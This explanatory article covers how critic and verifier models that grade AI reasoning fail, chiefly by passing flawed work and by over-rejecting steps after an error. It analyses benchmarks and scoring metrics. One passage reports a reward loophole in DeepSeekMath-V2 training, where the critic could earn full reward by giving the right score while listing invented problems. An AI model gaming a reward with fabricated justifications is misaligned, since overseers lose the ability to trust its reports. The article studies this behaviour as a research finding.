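# How critic models fail: reluctance to reject answers and exaggerated error propagation

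## What does a critic model do, and what counts as a failure?

A critic model is a language model or vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) that judges whether an answer to a question is correct. Many critics also judge each step of the reasoning behind the answer. Papers use other names for critics, including verifier, judge, validator and grader.

Researchers have critics check the reasoning because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Language models usually write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in plain text, before they answer. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematically trained experts check such steps one at a time. Of 500 solutions that reached the correct answer to olympiad-level problems, 259 contained at least one wrong step, compared with 7 of 200 for grade-school problems.

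*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for critics of visual reasoning, identifies three recurring faults in critic models. Critics have more trouble catching a misread picture than an error in verbal reasoning, a fault specific to images. The other two faults can also occur in text-only work. Reluctance to reject means that critics approve too much flawed work. Exaggerated error propagation means that critics, once they have found an error, also reject later steps that do not depend on it. Whether a study can detect either of these two faults depends on what the critic has to return and how the researchers count its verdicts.

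### What goes in and what comes out

The critic receives the question, the image if there is one, the reasoning split into steps, and the final answer. Papers define a step differently. Wu and colleagues treat each sentence as a step and allow at most five. Zheng and colleagues use paragraphs, but first had a language model redo the paragraph breaks because some solutions were split into tiny fragments and others into long blocks.

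The critic normally has no answer key, but critics that grade benchmark runs often have one. For example, the critic in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, gets the reference answer and a list of marking criteria, though by default it does not get the question's images or other media. Marking against a key should be easier, so good results there are weak evidence that critics do well without one.

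There are four common forms of output, and many critics combine them:

- One verdict on the whole piece of work. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) uses this form for mathematical proofs.
- A verdict on each step. The critic in VISCO returns true or false for every step and once more for the final answer.
- The position of the first wrong step. ProcessBench uses this form, with -1 standing for "no error".
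- A written explanation. VISCO requires a short one for each rejected step. The critic that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained to check proofs first summarises the problems it has found, then gives a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed).

Step verdicts carry the most information, since they determine both the overall verdict and the first wrong step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,860 human-graded steps from 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems, compares asking critics directly for the first wrong step with inferring it from their step verdicts. On a 100-point score that combines performance on correct and flawed solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 when asked directly and 62.8 when the answer was inferred. Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller open model, fell from 45.2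 to 33.6. Some apparent differences between critics are therefore due to how they were prompted.

Explanations matter because a critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Shao and colleagues noticed this loophole in their own training. They rewarded their critic for matching experts' scores, so it could get full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and listing invented problems. They trained a second model to check whether the listed problems were real and made its rating part of the reward. The second model's average rating of the critic's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the critic's scores. Some of that gain may only reflect a better fit to this one rater.

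### Where critics are used

One use of a critic is self-correction, in which a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. The proof-writing model of Shao and colleagues repeats this cycle until it gives its own proof full marks or runs out of attempts. A critic that approves too readily would end the cycle before the errors are fixed.

Critics also score other models. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Using critics saves human labor, since people took an estimated 200 hours to label the output of just five of the models.

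The third big use is in training, where the critic's verdicts become the reward. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe a common arrangement for medical, legal and financial questions. Each question comes with a list of criteria, criterion *j* carries a weight $w_j$, and the critic returns $V_j = 1$ if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. The reward for a medical answer is

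$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

so every false "met" on a criterion with positive weight pays the model for something it did not do. How much this hurts is less obvious than it sounds. On one set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Grok 4.20 as critic scored 0.46, and the same model trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37, although GPT oss 20B agreed better with the reference judges. Very weak critics did do damage in some runs: a smaller model trained with one of them ended up well below where it had started. Plesner and colleagues do not separate false approvals from false rejections, so their results leave open which kind is worse for training.

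### A worked example

Suppose the question is: "A bakery bakes 6 trays of 15 rolls and sells 70 rolls. It opens at 7 in the morning and closes at 4 in the afternoon. How many rolls are left, and for how many hours was it open?" A model reasons through the five steps below and answers "10 rolls, 9 hours". The correct answer is 20 rolls and 9 hours.

| Step | Reasoning | Status | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C |
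|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bakery baked 6 trays with 15 rolls on each. | correct | approves | approves | approves |
| 2 | 6 × 15 = 80, so it baked 80 rolls. | wrong (should be 90) | approves | rejects | rejects |
| 3 | 80 − 70 = 10, so 10 rolls are left. | wrong (should be 20) | approves | rejects | rejects |
| 4 | It opened at 7 in the morning and closed at 4 in the afternoon. | correct | approves | rejects | approves |
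| 5 | From 7 to 4 is 9 hours, so it was open for 9 hours. | correct | approves | rejects | approves |

Step 2 contains a native error, a mistake made within the step itself. Step 3 contains an inherited error, because its subtraction is correct but starts from a wrong number. The premises of a step are the earlier steps, or the facts in the question, that it depends on. Step 2 is a premise of step 3. The only premise of step 5 is step 4, which restates the question, so the multiplication error in step 2 cannot affect step 5.

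Critic A approves everything, which is reluctance to reject in its purest form. Critic B finds the error and then rejects everything after it, so it shows exaggerated error propagation. Critic C is right. (Benchmarks disagree about step 3. Under a rule that asks only whether a step follows from what came before, step 3 would count as correct and critic C should approve it.)

Suppose the critics return a single verdict on the whole solution. B and C both reject it, so the verdict doesn't distinguish them. Asking for the first wrong step doesn't help either, because both critics name step 2. Only step-by-step verdicts show that B went on to reject two correct steps. ProcessBench stops at the first error, so it cannot measure exaggerated error propagation. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because the status of later steps is open to dispute. A single verdict can also make a critic look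 better than it is. A critic that rejected only step 5 would get credit for rejecting a flawed solution, even though it missed both real errors and rejected a correct step.

### Two rates in place of one accuracy

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the obvious way to score the three critics, but it doesn't distinguish between the opposite faults of Critics A and B. Critic A is right about steps 1, 4 and 5, and Critic B is right about steps 1, 2 and 3, so both score 60%. Critic C scores 100%.

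Two separate rates tell them apart:

- The *acceptance rate on correct work* is the number of correct items the critic approves, divided by the number of correct items.
- The *rejection rate on flawed work* is the number of flawed items the critic rejects, divided by the number of flawed items.

The item a critic judges may be a step, a whole solution or a final answer. Suppose two critics judge the same five steps, of which three are correct and two are flawed. Critic A accepts all three correct steps (100%) but rejects neither of the flawed ones (0%). Critic B accepts only one correct step (33%) but rejects both flawed ones (100%).

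Accuracy misleads most when flawed items are rare, as they often are when good models produce the work. In the data of Jain and colleagues, people judged only about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. At that rate, 400 items would include 370 correct and 30 flawed ones. A critic that approves all 400 would score 92.5%, even though it catches no flaws. A critic that approves 90% of the correct items and rejects 90% of the flawed ones would be right 333 + 27 = 360 times and score 90%. With 200 correct and 200 flawed items, the same two critics would score 50% and 90%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises this objection to choosing judges by accuracy in safety evaluations, where one class often heavily outnumbers the other.

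A milder version of the problem appears in published comparisons. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compares Jev, a verifier that does not generate text, with Astra, a frontier language model, at checking whether source documents support a claim. The documents supported 60% of the claims. Jev marked 58.4% as supported and Astra 49.7%. Jev had higher accuracy, 79.8% to 78.4%, but Astra led 79.6 to 79.3 when supported and unsupported claims had equal weight in the pooled data. The winner changed with the metric, though the gaps are too small to establish that either system is better.

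The usual fix is balanced accuracy, the mean of the two rates. It gives 50% to a critic that approves everything, whatever the mix of items. It also gives 50% to a critic that rejects everything, as *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, points out, so it doesn't show whether a critic wrongly approves or wrongly rejects more often. Many benchmarks instead use the harmonic mean of the two rates, which Pandit and colleagues call balanced F1 (the 100-point score quoted above for Gemini and Seed-OSS). The harmonic mean penalizes a one-sided critic much more, because it falls to zero when either rate does, but it doesn't show which side the critic leans to either.

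A critic can fail in two different ways. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) calls a critic under-critical when it passes flawed work and over-critical when it rejects correct work, and uses *strictness* for its overall readiness to reject. Strictness is separate from the ability to tell good work from bad. A critic that rejects 30% of items at random will reject 30% of flawed work and accept 70% of correct work. If it rejects 80% at random, those rates become 80% and 20%. They add up to 100% in both cases, and only a critic with some ability to tell good work from bad can exceed that. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs that check the work of AI agents, therefore uses the sum of the two rates minus 100 as its main score. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

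For the same reason, a low rejection rate alone doesn't show reluctance. A critic that accepts 50% of correct work and rejects 50% of flawed work is guessing. A gap between the two rates suggests reluctance when the critic accepts most correct work but rejects little flawed work.

### A trap in the vocabulary

Most papers on critics call correct work the "positive" class. The acceptance rate on correct work is then the true positive rate (TPR), and the rejection rate on flawed work is the true negative rate (TNR). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the medical terms sensitivity and specificity for the same two rates.

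In VISCO, Wu and colleagues count the errors a critic finds, so "incorrect" is the positive class and a false positive is a correct step that the critic wrongly rejected. In most other papers, a false positive is flawed work that the critic let through. *UDHRBench* (2026), in which language models judge whether responses violate human rights, also treats violations as the positive class. It reports that one judge, Fanar, produced roughly fourteen false negatives for every false positive in one setting. Fanar was therefore far too lenient, but a reader used to the more common convention would conclude that it was far too harsh.

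"F1" has the same problem. In VISCO it combines precision (the share of rejected items that really are flawed) with the rejection rate on flawed work. In ProcessBench and Hard2Verify it combines the two rates. One critic above was right on 360 of 400 items. It rejected 27 flawed items and 37 correct ones, so its precision is 27/64, or 42%. Its F1 is 57% by the VISCO definition and 90% by the ProcessBench and Hard2Verify definition. The figures below therefore give the two rates separately wherever the sources allow it.

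When the task is to find the first wrong step, Zhou and colleagues credit a rejection only if the critic identifies the right step. A critic that blamed step 3 of the bakery solution would fail, even though it rejected the solution. TNR on such a benchmark therefore counts both approving flawed work and rejecting it at the wrong step as failures, but only the approvals are evidence of reluctance to reject.

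## How were the two patterns first found?

Wu and colleagues came across the two faults while studying self-correction on questions about pictures. With critiques written by people, the best models in their study could fix up to 76% of wrong answers, but they did much worse with their own. The researchers then examined what was wrong with the models' critiques. They released their paper in December 2024 and published it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2025.

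### The answers and their labels

VISCO takes its pictures and questions from 18 older datasets, which cover eight kinds of task. Some are reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and science problems, and the others are perception tasks, such as reading text in a picture or saying where one object is relative to another. Seven models wrote the answers: GPT-4o, three sizes of InternVL2 and three sizes of LLaVA-v1.6. The researchers dropped any answer with more than five sentences of reasoning.

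They then compared the 1,645 final answers with the answer keys and found that 502 were wrong. Annotators read the reasoning behind the other 1,143 and found mistakes in 179. Three annotators, all computer science students with some AI experience, then judged every step of the 681 flawed answers. They had practiced on 30 examples that are not in the benchmark, and each wrote a short explanation for every wrong step.

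| Type of answer | Answers | Steps | Wrong steps | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 502 | 1,713 | 1,046 | 667 |
| Right final answer, flawed reasoning | 179 | 650 | 300 | 350 |
| No error | 964 | 3,241 | 0 | 3,241 |
| Total | 1,645 | 5,604 | 1,346 | 4,258 |

The flawed answers contain 1,017 correct steps, 43% of all the steps in them. A critic that found one mistake and then marked every step in the answer as wrong would misjudge all of those correct steps.

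The annotators did not always agree with each other. Wu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 64.76, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 100 means perfect agreement. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck. In the flawed answers, 57% of the steps are wrong according to the final labels. Two people who each rejected 57% of steps at random would agree about 51% of the time. If the reported kappa covers these steps, it corresponds to agreement on roughly 83% of them, so about one step in six was in dispute at first. The annotators met after every 50 samples to settle their differences.

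Inherited errors are one likely source of dispute. The critics are instructed to "Evaluate each step in isolation" and to check whether the facts and calculations within the step are accurate. These instructions don't make clear how to judge step 3 of the bakery solution, where the calculation is accurate but the resulting fact is not.

### Three F1 scores and their average

Wu and colleagues tested 24 models as critics, none of which saw the answer key. They scored the verdicts with F1, which in VISCO combines precision with the rejection rate on flawed work. If a critic rejects $R$ items, $E$ items are really flawed, and $T$ items fall into both groups, then

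$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{R + E}$$

Wu and colleagues calculate it three times:

- At answer level, the items are final answers.
- At step level, the items are the individual steps.
- At explanation level, the items are again steps, but a rejection only counts towards $T$ if the critic also explained the error correctly.

GPT-4o compared each of the critic's explanations with the three human explanations, and the critic's score was the average result. Wu and colleagues checked 100 of these comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 80.

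Their headline score, VISCore, is the geometric mean of the three F1 scores. GPT-4o had the highest VISCore, with 63.0 for answers, 57.2 for steps and 39.8 for explanations:

$$\text{VISCore} = (63.0 \times 57.2 \times 39.8)^{1/3} \approx 52.3$$

The published score is 52.36, and the small difference comes from rounding. An ordinary average would give GPT-4o 53.3, so the choice of mean makes little difference to its score. DeepSeek-VL-7B, which gives verdicts but can't explain them, is affected a lot more. It scored 21.8, 15.7 and 1.2, for an ordinary average of 12.9 but a VISCore of only 7.5. The researchers had people compare pairs of critiques on 200 items, and VISCore correlated more strongly with their preferences than the ordinary average did (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.42).

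The order of the top two models is uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 51.3 but judged steps slightly better than GPT-4o (58.1 to 57.2). GPT-4o scored higher on answers and explanations, but it had also graded the explanations and written some of the answers under review.

The human score of 86.5 needs more caution because it comes from one of the three annotators, who judged 265 randomly chosen answers while knowing the true answers. That person's answer-level F1 of 100 therefore doesn't measure human skill, and knowing the right answer must also have made wrong steps easier to spot. Giving GPT-4o a perfect 100 for answers would raise its VISCore from 52.4 to about 61, which still leaves a large gap. It is unknown how much of that gap would remain if the annotator had worked without the true answers. Even with them, the annotator reached only 71.4 for explanations, so GPT-4o's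 39.8 looks less poor than it would against a maximum of 100.

### Why a coin flip beats many of the critics

Wu and colleagues give a score of 37.9 for random guessing on answers and 32.0 on steps. These numbers follow from how rare errors are in the data. A critic that flips a coin rejects half of the flawed answers, so its rejection rate on flawed work is 50%. Of the answers it rejects, 30.5% are really flawed, because that is the share of flawed answers overall. Hence

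$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.305 \times 0.5}{0.305 + 0.5} \approx 0.379$$

The same calculation for steps, of which 24.0% are wrong, gives about 32.5. (At answer level, "flawed" means a wrong final answer, so the 179 right answers with bad reasoning count as correct.)

Most of the models below 70 billion parameters scored worse than the coin flip. Wu and colleagues conclude that real critical ability typically appears in vision-language models at around 70 billion parameters. The larger models did better overall, especially at explaining errors. But comparing scores with chance is a poor way to establish a threshold, because this kind of F1 depends heavily on how often a critic rejects answers.

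A critic that rejected every answer would score 46.8 for answers, well above the score from a coin flip. Llama-3.2-90B, one of the largest open models in the study, also scored 46.8. A critic that rejected 5.7% of answers at random would score only 9.6. A low score can therefore come from poor judgment, rejecting too few answers, or both.

LLaVA-v1.6-34B marked just 5.7% of its inputs as incorrect and scored 23.6 for answers. That is far below the score from coin-flip verdicts, but more than twice what random verdicts would score at the same rejection rate. The model could tell good work from bad to some extent, but it rarely rejected anything. The smaller LLaVA-v1.6-7B scored 44.6 for answers but only 6.9 for explanations, which probably means it rejected freely and often for the wrong reasons.

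### How rarely critics said "incorrect"

LLaVA-v1.6-34B, at 5.7%, is the clearest case of what Wu and colleagues call reluctance to "say no". The true share of errors is at least four times as high, whether counted by answers or by steps.

GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret. It marked 24.1% of its inputs as incorrect, but Wu and colleagues do not specify whether this is a share of answers or of steps. If it is a share of answers, GPT-4o rejected too few, since 30.5% of them were wrong. If it is a share of steps, the rate almost exactly matches the true rate of 24.0%, and GPT-4o showed no overall reluctance to mark steps as incorrect.

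Rearranging the F1 formula gives $T = F_1 (R + E)/2$, and from $T$ one can calculate the two rates that F1 does not show. The table below gives these rates under both readings, assuming that the published F1 scores and rejection rates come from the same verdicts.

| Critic | Unit of the "incorrect" rate | Rejection rate on flawed work | Acceptance rate on correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | answers | 56% | 90% |
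| GPT-4o | steps | 57% | 86% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | answers | 14% | 98% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | steps | 9% | 95% |

On either reading, LLaVA-v1.6-34B let through the great majority of errors. GPT-4o let through a little over 40% of them, while it wrongly rejected only 10% to 14% of correct work. Some of that gap, which looks like reluctance, is to be expected from any uncertain critic. When three quarters of all steps are correct, a critic that is unsure about a step will be right more often if it approves.

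The near match between 24.1% and 24.0% could also hide two opposite mistakes. A critic might reject too little until it finds an error and too much afterward, and its total number of rejections could still be about right. To detect this, one has to look at where in the reasoning the rejections fall.

### One error and the steps after it

For this purpose Wu and colleagues used the odds ratio, a standard measure of how strongly two yes-or-no events go together. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Here the event is an error in a later step, and the odds ratio compares cases with and without an earlier error:

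$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds of a later error, given an earlier error}}{\text{odds of a later error, given no earlier error}}$$

A ratio of 1 means earlier errors do not affect later ones. The invented numbers below illustrate the measure for 200 later steps, first with human labels and then with a critic's verdicts.

| Source of the judgments | Earlier step | Later step wrong | Later step correct | Odds |
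|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | wrong | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Human labels | correct | 10 | 90 | 1/9 |
| Critic | wrong | 75 | 25 | 3 |
| Critic | correct | 10 | 90 | 1/9 |

The human labels give an odds ratio of 1 ÷ (1/9) = 9, and the critic's verdicts give 3 ÷ (1/9) = 27. In this example, the critic's odds of marking a step wrong are the same as the humans' after a correct step, but three times as high after an error.

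The ratio should be well above 1 even with perfect labels, because some later steps use the result of an earlier wrong step, and a question hard enough to cause one mistake will often cause another. A high ratio in a critic's verdicts is therefore evidence of exaggerated error propagation only if it exceeds the ratio in the human labels for the same answers. Wu and colleagues compared the two and found that earlier and later errors were more strongly linked in the critics' verdicts than in the human labels.

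Random mistakes by the critics are unlikely to explain the high odds ratio, because they would scatter the rejections and push the ratio towards 1. A more serious alternative is that the critic forms an impression of the answer as a whole. For example, it might conclude that the final answer is wrong and then mark most of the steps wrong to match. Its rejections would then cluster in the same answers and the odds ratio would be high, even if the critic did not assume that errors spread from one step to the next.

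Wu and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. They inserted an error into the middle of correct reasoning and looked at the critics' verdicts on the steps that followed. The critics rejected those steps more often than they had without the error. The question stayed the same, so its difficulty can't explain the difference.

In the bakery example, one could take a correct solution and change "6 × 15 = 90" to "6 × 15 = 80". The steps about opening hours don't depend on the multiplication, so a critic that then rejected them would clearly be wrong. The step "90 − 70 = 20, so 20 rolls are left" is less clear-cut. If left unchanged, it is still true, so a critic that judges it in isolation should approve it, but a critic might reject it because it no longer follows from the previous step. Testing these two kinds of later step separately would give stronger evidence of exaggeration than counting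 them together.

The experiment also does not fully rule out the whole-answer explanation, in which an inserted error makes a critic distrust everything in the answer, including the steps before it. If critics also became harsher on those earlier steps, "error propagation" would be the wrong name for what they do. The practical damage would be similar, since critics would still reject correct steps.

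Two features of the data limit how widely the result applies. The answers average 3.4 steps, so an error in the middle usually has only one or two steps after it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their five-step limit may keep the findings from applying to complex reasoning. The errors were also deliberately inserted into otherwise correct reasoning, where they may stand out more than mistakes a model makes by itself.

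### Misread pictures

The remaining pattern concerns the pictures themselves. Critics were worse at judging steps in perception tasks than in reasoning tasks:

| Critic | Step-level F1, reasoning tasks | Step-level F1, perception tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.4 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.0 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 49.1 | 30.5 |
| Random guessing | 33.1 | 30.5 |

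Errors are slightly rarer in the perception tasks, which lowers the score for random guessing by 2.6 points. This explains only a small part of the drop in the critics' scores, which fell by 8 to 19 points. Llama-3.2-90B did no better than chance on perception steps. The human annotator did not struggle with perception tasks and explained errors better in them (76.4) than in reasoning tasks (66.8), but again had access to the true answers.

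Wu and colleagues also reviewed 100 cases by hand and sorted the errors separately for the two kinds of task. They took the result as further evidence that critics struggle more with visual perception than with verbal reasoning.

Results from a different benchmark later supported this pattern. *VisualPRM* (2025) introduced *VisualProcessBench*, a set of 2,866 solutions to picture-based problems in which critics must find every wrong step. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that misread pictures dominate the step errors there. In their example, a trained critic rewarded a step about a "cylindrical hole" that did not exist.

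Wang and colleagues then tried to separate errors in reading the picture from errors in reasoning. They asked the model that wrote the solution to state which visual fact each step relied on. Another model extracted facts such as lengths and angles from the picture, and the critic received these. When the extracted facts conflicted with those in the solution, the system also moved the scores of the steps that depended on the picture towards neutral. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, improved from 58.5 to 65.5 on a score that averages the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for wrong steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 67.1 to 68.6. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the extracted facts, performance fell steadily as the corruption increased.

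So for some critics, misreading the picture is a substantial part of the problem. It may also contribute to their apparent reluctance to reject answers, because a critic that misreads a diagram in the same way as the solution has no basis for rejecting the answer. Either most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining errors have another cause, or the extracted facts were not good enough to help.

### Do newer models repeat the result?

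VISCO's critics are models from 2024. Although Wu and colleagues invite others to submit results to the benchmark's leaderboard, in September 2025 it still listed only the original 24 models, with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at the top. No one seems to have published a re-run of VISCO on newer models since. Other benchmarks have tested newer models on related tasks, but they do not measure quite the same things.

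VisualProcessBench has the closest labels, marking every step as correct, wrong or neutral (a step that involves no reasoning or adds nothing new). One could calculate an odds ratio from such labels, but the published scores average performance on correct and wrong steps, so they don't show how strict a critic is or which steps it rejects.

In *MM-CRITIC*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 4,471 answers from more than 500 kinds of task and asked critics whether each answer was correct. o4-mini was right 90.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.5% and GPT-4o 83.0%. These accuracies can't be compared with VISCO's much lower F1 scores, because both the metric and the data differ. GPT-4o also supplied the labels, using the reference answers as a guide. Zeng and colleagues do not report separate accuracies for correct and flawed answers, so a lenient critic and a harsh one could get the same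 result.

The most informative later test for reluctance is in *MMErroR*, by Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026). They had GPT-5 write pieces of reasoning about pictures, with exactly one error in each piece, and kept 1,997 examples after several rounds of human checks. In one version, the critic is told that there is an error and must choose its type from four options, such as a misread picture or a misunderstood question. In the other, the critic may also answer "No Error".

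| Critic | Accuracy when told there is an error | Accuracy when "No Error" is an option | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 61.4% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3% | 58.5% | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0% | 55.2% | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.2% | 51.6% | 8.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 50.2% | 28.7% | 21.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 18.1% | 21.3 |

All twelve models that Shi and colleagues tested did worse when they could answer "No Error". The drop in scores understates how often they approved flawed reasoning, because an approval lowers a critic's score only if the critic would otherwise have named the right type of error. If the approvals were spread evenly over the examples, Gemini 3 Pro would have approved about 8% of them and Llama 4 Maverick about 54%. Critics probably approve more often when they can't identify the error, which would make the true shares higher.

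These results suggest that the strongest newer models are much less likely than weaker ones to approve flawed reasoning. But because every example contains an error, the results don't show how often Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or any other model tested would reject correct reasoning. A critic that rejected everything would not be penalized in the second version of the test. Shi and colleagues also limited each example to a single error and did not ask for verdicts on individual steps, so their test provides no evidence about exaggerated error propagation.

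## How common is reluctance to reject, and do newer models still show it?

Most critics in studies from 2025 and 2026 still accept correct work more reliably than they reject flawed work. The gap between the two rates ranges from almost nothing to about 97 percentage points, and a few recent critics show the opposite pattern. The evidence comes from several different tasks: feedback on student programs, steps in competition mathematics, whole proofs, and recordings of agents that operate a computer.

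### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues found a very wide gap on a seemingly easy task, judging feedback on faulty student programs from introductory Python exercises. The 14 critics had written the feedback themselves, and each judged its own and the other 13's. Feedback counted as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that the student had not written. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models, and 453 of the 5,973 items were invalid.

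Most of the critics accepted more than 96% of valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Critics that people rated highly in chatbot comparisons did not always have a good rejection rate, and newer models did not steadily improve at estimating feedback quality.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest rejection rate for bad answers (53.5%) and the lowest acceptance rate for good ones (83.8%). It gained more in rejecting bad answers than it lost in accepting good ones, though Jain and colleagues present this as a trade-off. The sum of the two rates minus 100 measures how well a critic tells good answers from bad. Gemini scores 37, while a critic that accepts 96% of good answers and rejects 25% of bad ones scores 21.

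Gemini would still be an awkward critic here because so little of the feedback is invalid. In a batch of 370 valid and 30 invalid items, it would reject about 16 of the invalid items and 60 of the valid ones. The more lenient critic would reject 7 or 8 invalid items and 15 valid ones. Someone who checked only the rejected items would find twice as many real flaws with Gemini, but would have to read more than three times as many items.

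About 9.7% of the critics' verdicts in the study were missing, mostly because a model's output did not fit the required format. If verdicts were missing more often when the feedback was confusing, complete data might change the two rates, but it is unlikely to close the gap of more than 70 points between them.

### Steps in competition mathematics

Hard2Verify reports both rates for 29 critics on much harder material. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and similar contests and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees, then labeled 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. Unlike the critics, the annotators had the official solutions.

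The table gives the rates for single steps and for whole solutions. A critic counts as rejecting a solution if it rejects any step, and a solution is flawed if any step is wrong. The published percentages imply 42 correct solutions and 158 flawed ones, so the verdict on a single correct solution changes the rate for correct solutions by more than two percentage points.

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected |
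|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 81% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% | 48% | 90% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 98% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 98% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87% | 28% | 44% | 82% |

All 29 critics were better at accepting correct steps than at rejecting wrong ones. Among the critics that write out their verdicts, the weaker ones failed mainly by accepting nearly everything. GPT-4.1 accepted every step in 80% of the flawed solutions, while GPT-5 did so in 6%.

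The labeling rule accounts for some of the low step-level rates. Hard2Verify counts inherited errors as wrong and instructs critics to do the same. A critic that caught every error where it first appeared but approved the steps built on it would therefore have a low rejection rate for steps, but it would still reject every flawed solution. Approving inherited errors therefore can't be the main problem with GPT-4.1 or Llama-3.3-70B.

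Some disagreements may also be about how much justification a proof needs. Pandit and colleagues describe two errors that Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, missed. In one, a solution made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In the other, a proof by cases left out a case. Neither step contains an obviously false statement, and a critic with a looser standard of proof would approve both.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, in the last row of the table, looks lenient when one counts steps and harsh when one counts solutions, although the verdicts are the same. It is a process reward model, which is trained to give each step a score, and a cutoff turns that score into a verdict. Solutions in Hard2Verify have about nine steps on average, and wrongly rejecting one step means rejecting a correct solution. If a critic wrongly rejected 13% of correct steps at random, it would accept fewer than 30% of correct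 nine-step solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also go from slightly lenient to slightly strict when one counts solutions instead of steps.

### Rejections at the wrong step

Pandit and colleagues also asked the critics to find the first incorrect step, as the older benchmark ProcessBench does. The rejection rate on this task counts a rejection only if the critic identifies that step, so a low rate can mean that the critic approves too much or that it misplaces the error.

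Skywork-PRM-7B, another process reward model, is the most extreme example. It was one of the harshest critics in the study, rejecting 96% of the flawed solutions and 82% of the correct ones. But it located the error in only 5% of the flawed solutions, and that figure alone would make it look like one of the most lenient.

The acceptance rate on correct solutions helps to tell the two kinds of failure apart:

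| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected at the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 12% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43% | 10% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 18% | 5% |

GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen2.5-72B have the same rate in the last column, but Qwen2.5-72B rejected 57% of the correct solutions. It very likely rejected flawed solutions at least as often. If so, it blamed the wrong step in at least 47% of the flawed solutions. Llama-3.3-70B accepted almost every correct solution, so its 1% probably does reflect leniency.

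When Pandit and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly for the first wrong step, it found the right one in 53% of the flawed solutions. It probably rejected many of the other 47% at the wrong step rather than accepting them, because the direct question made it much more willing to reject. It rejected 48% of the correct solutions when asked this way, compared with 19% when it gave a verdict on every step.

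### Whole proofs

Language models that grade proofs also tend to be lenient. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts graded the proofs from 0 to 1, and proofs scoring at least 0.9 passed. Seven language models graded the same proofs using marking criteria that the experts had revised.

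The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues report how many each model passed overall, and for some models the share of bad proofs that it wrongly passed. The acceptance rate on good proofs follows from these figures. If $a$ is the acceptance rate and $r$ is the rejection rate, then

$$\text{overall pass rate} = 0.677\,a + 0.323\,(1 - r)$$

Llama 4 Maverick accepted 90.2% of all proofs and 74.8% of the bad ones, so it must have accepted about 98% of the good ones. The acceptance rate for GPT-5.2 Pro in the table comes from the same calculation. The rate for DeepSeek-V3 was published, and it is consistent with this calculation.

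| Critic | Passed overall | Good proofs accepted | Bad proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 98% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 91% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 88% | 60% |

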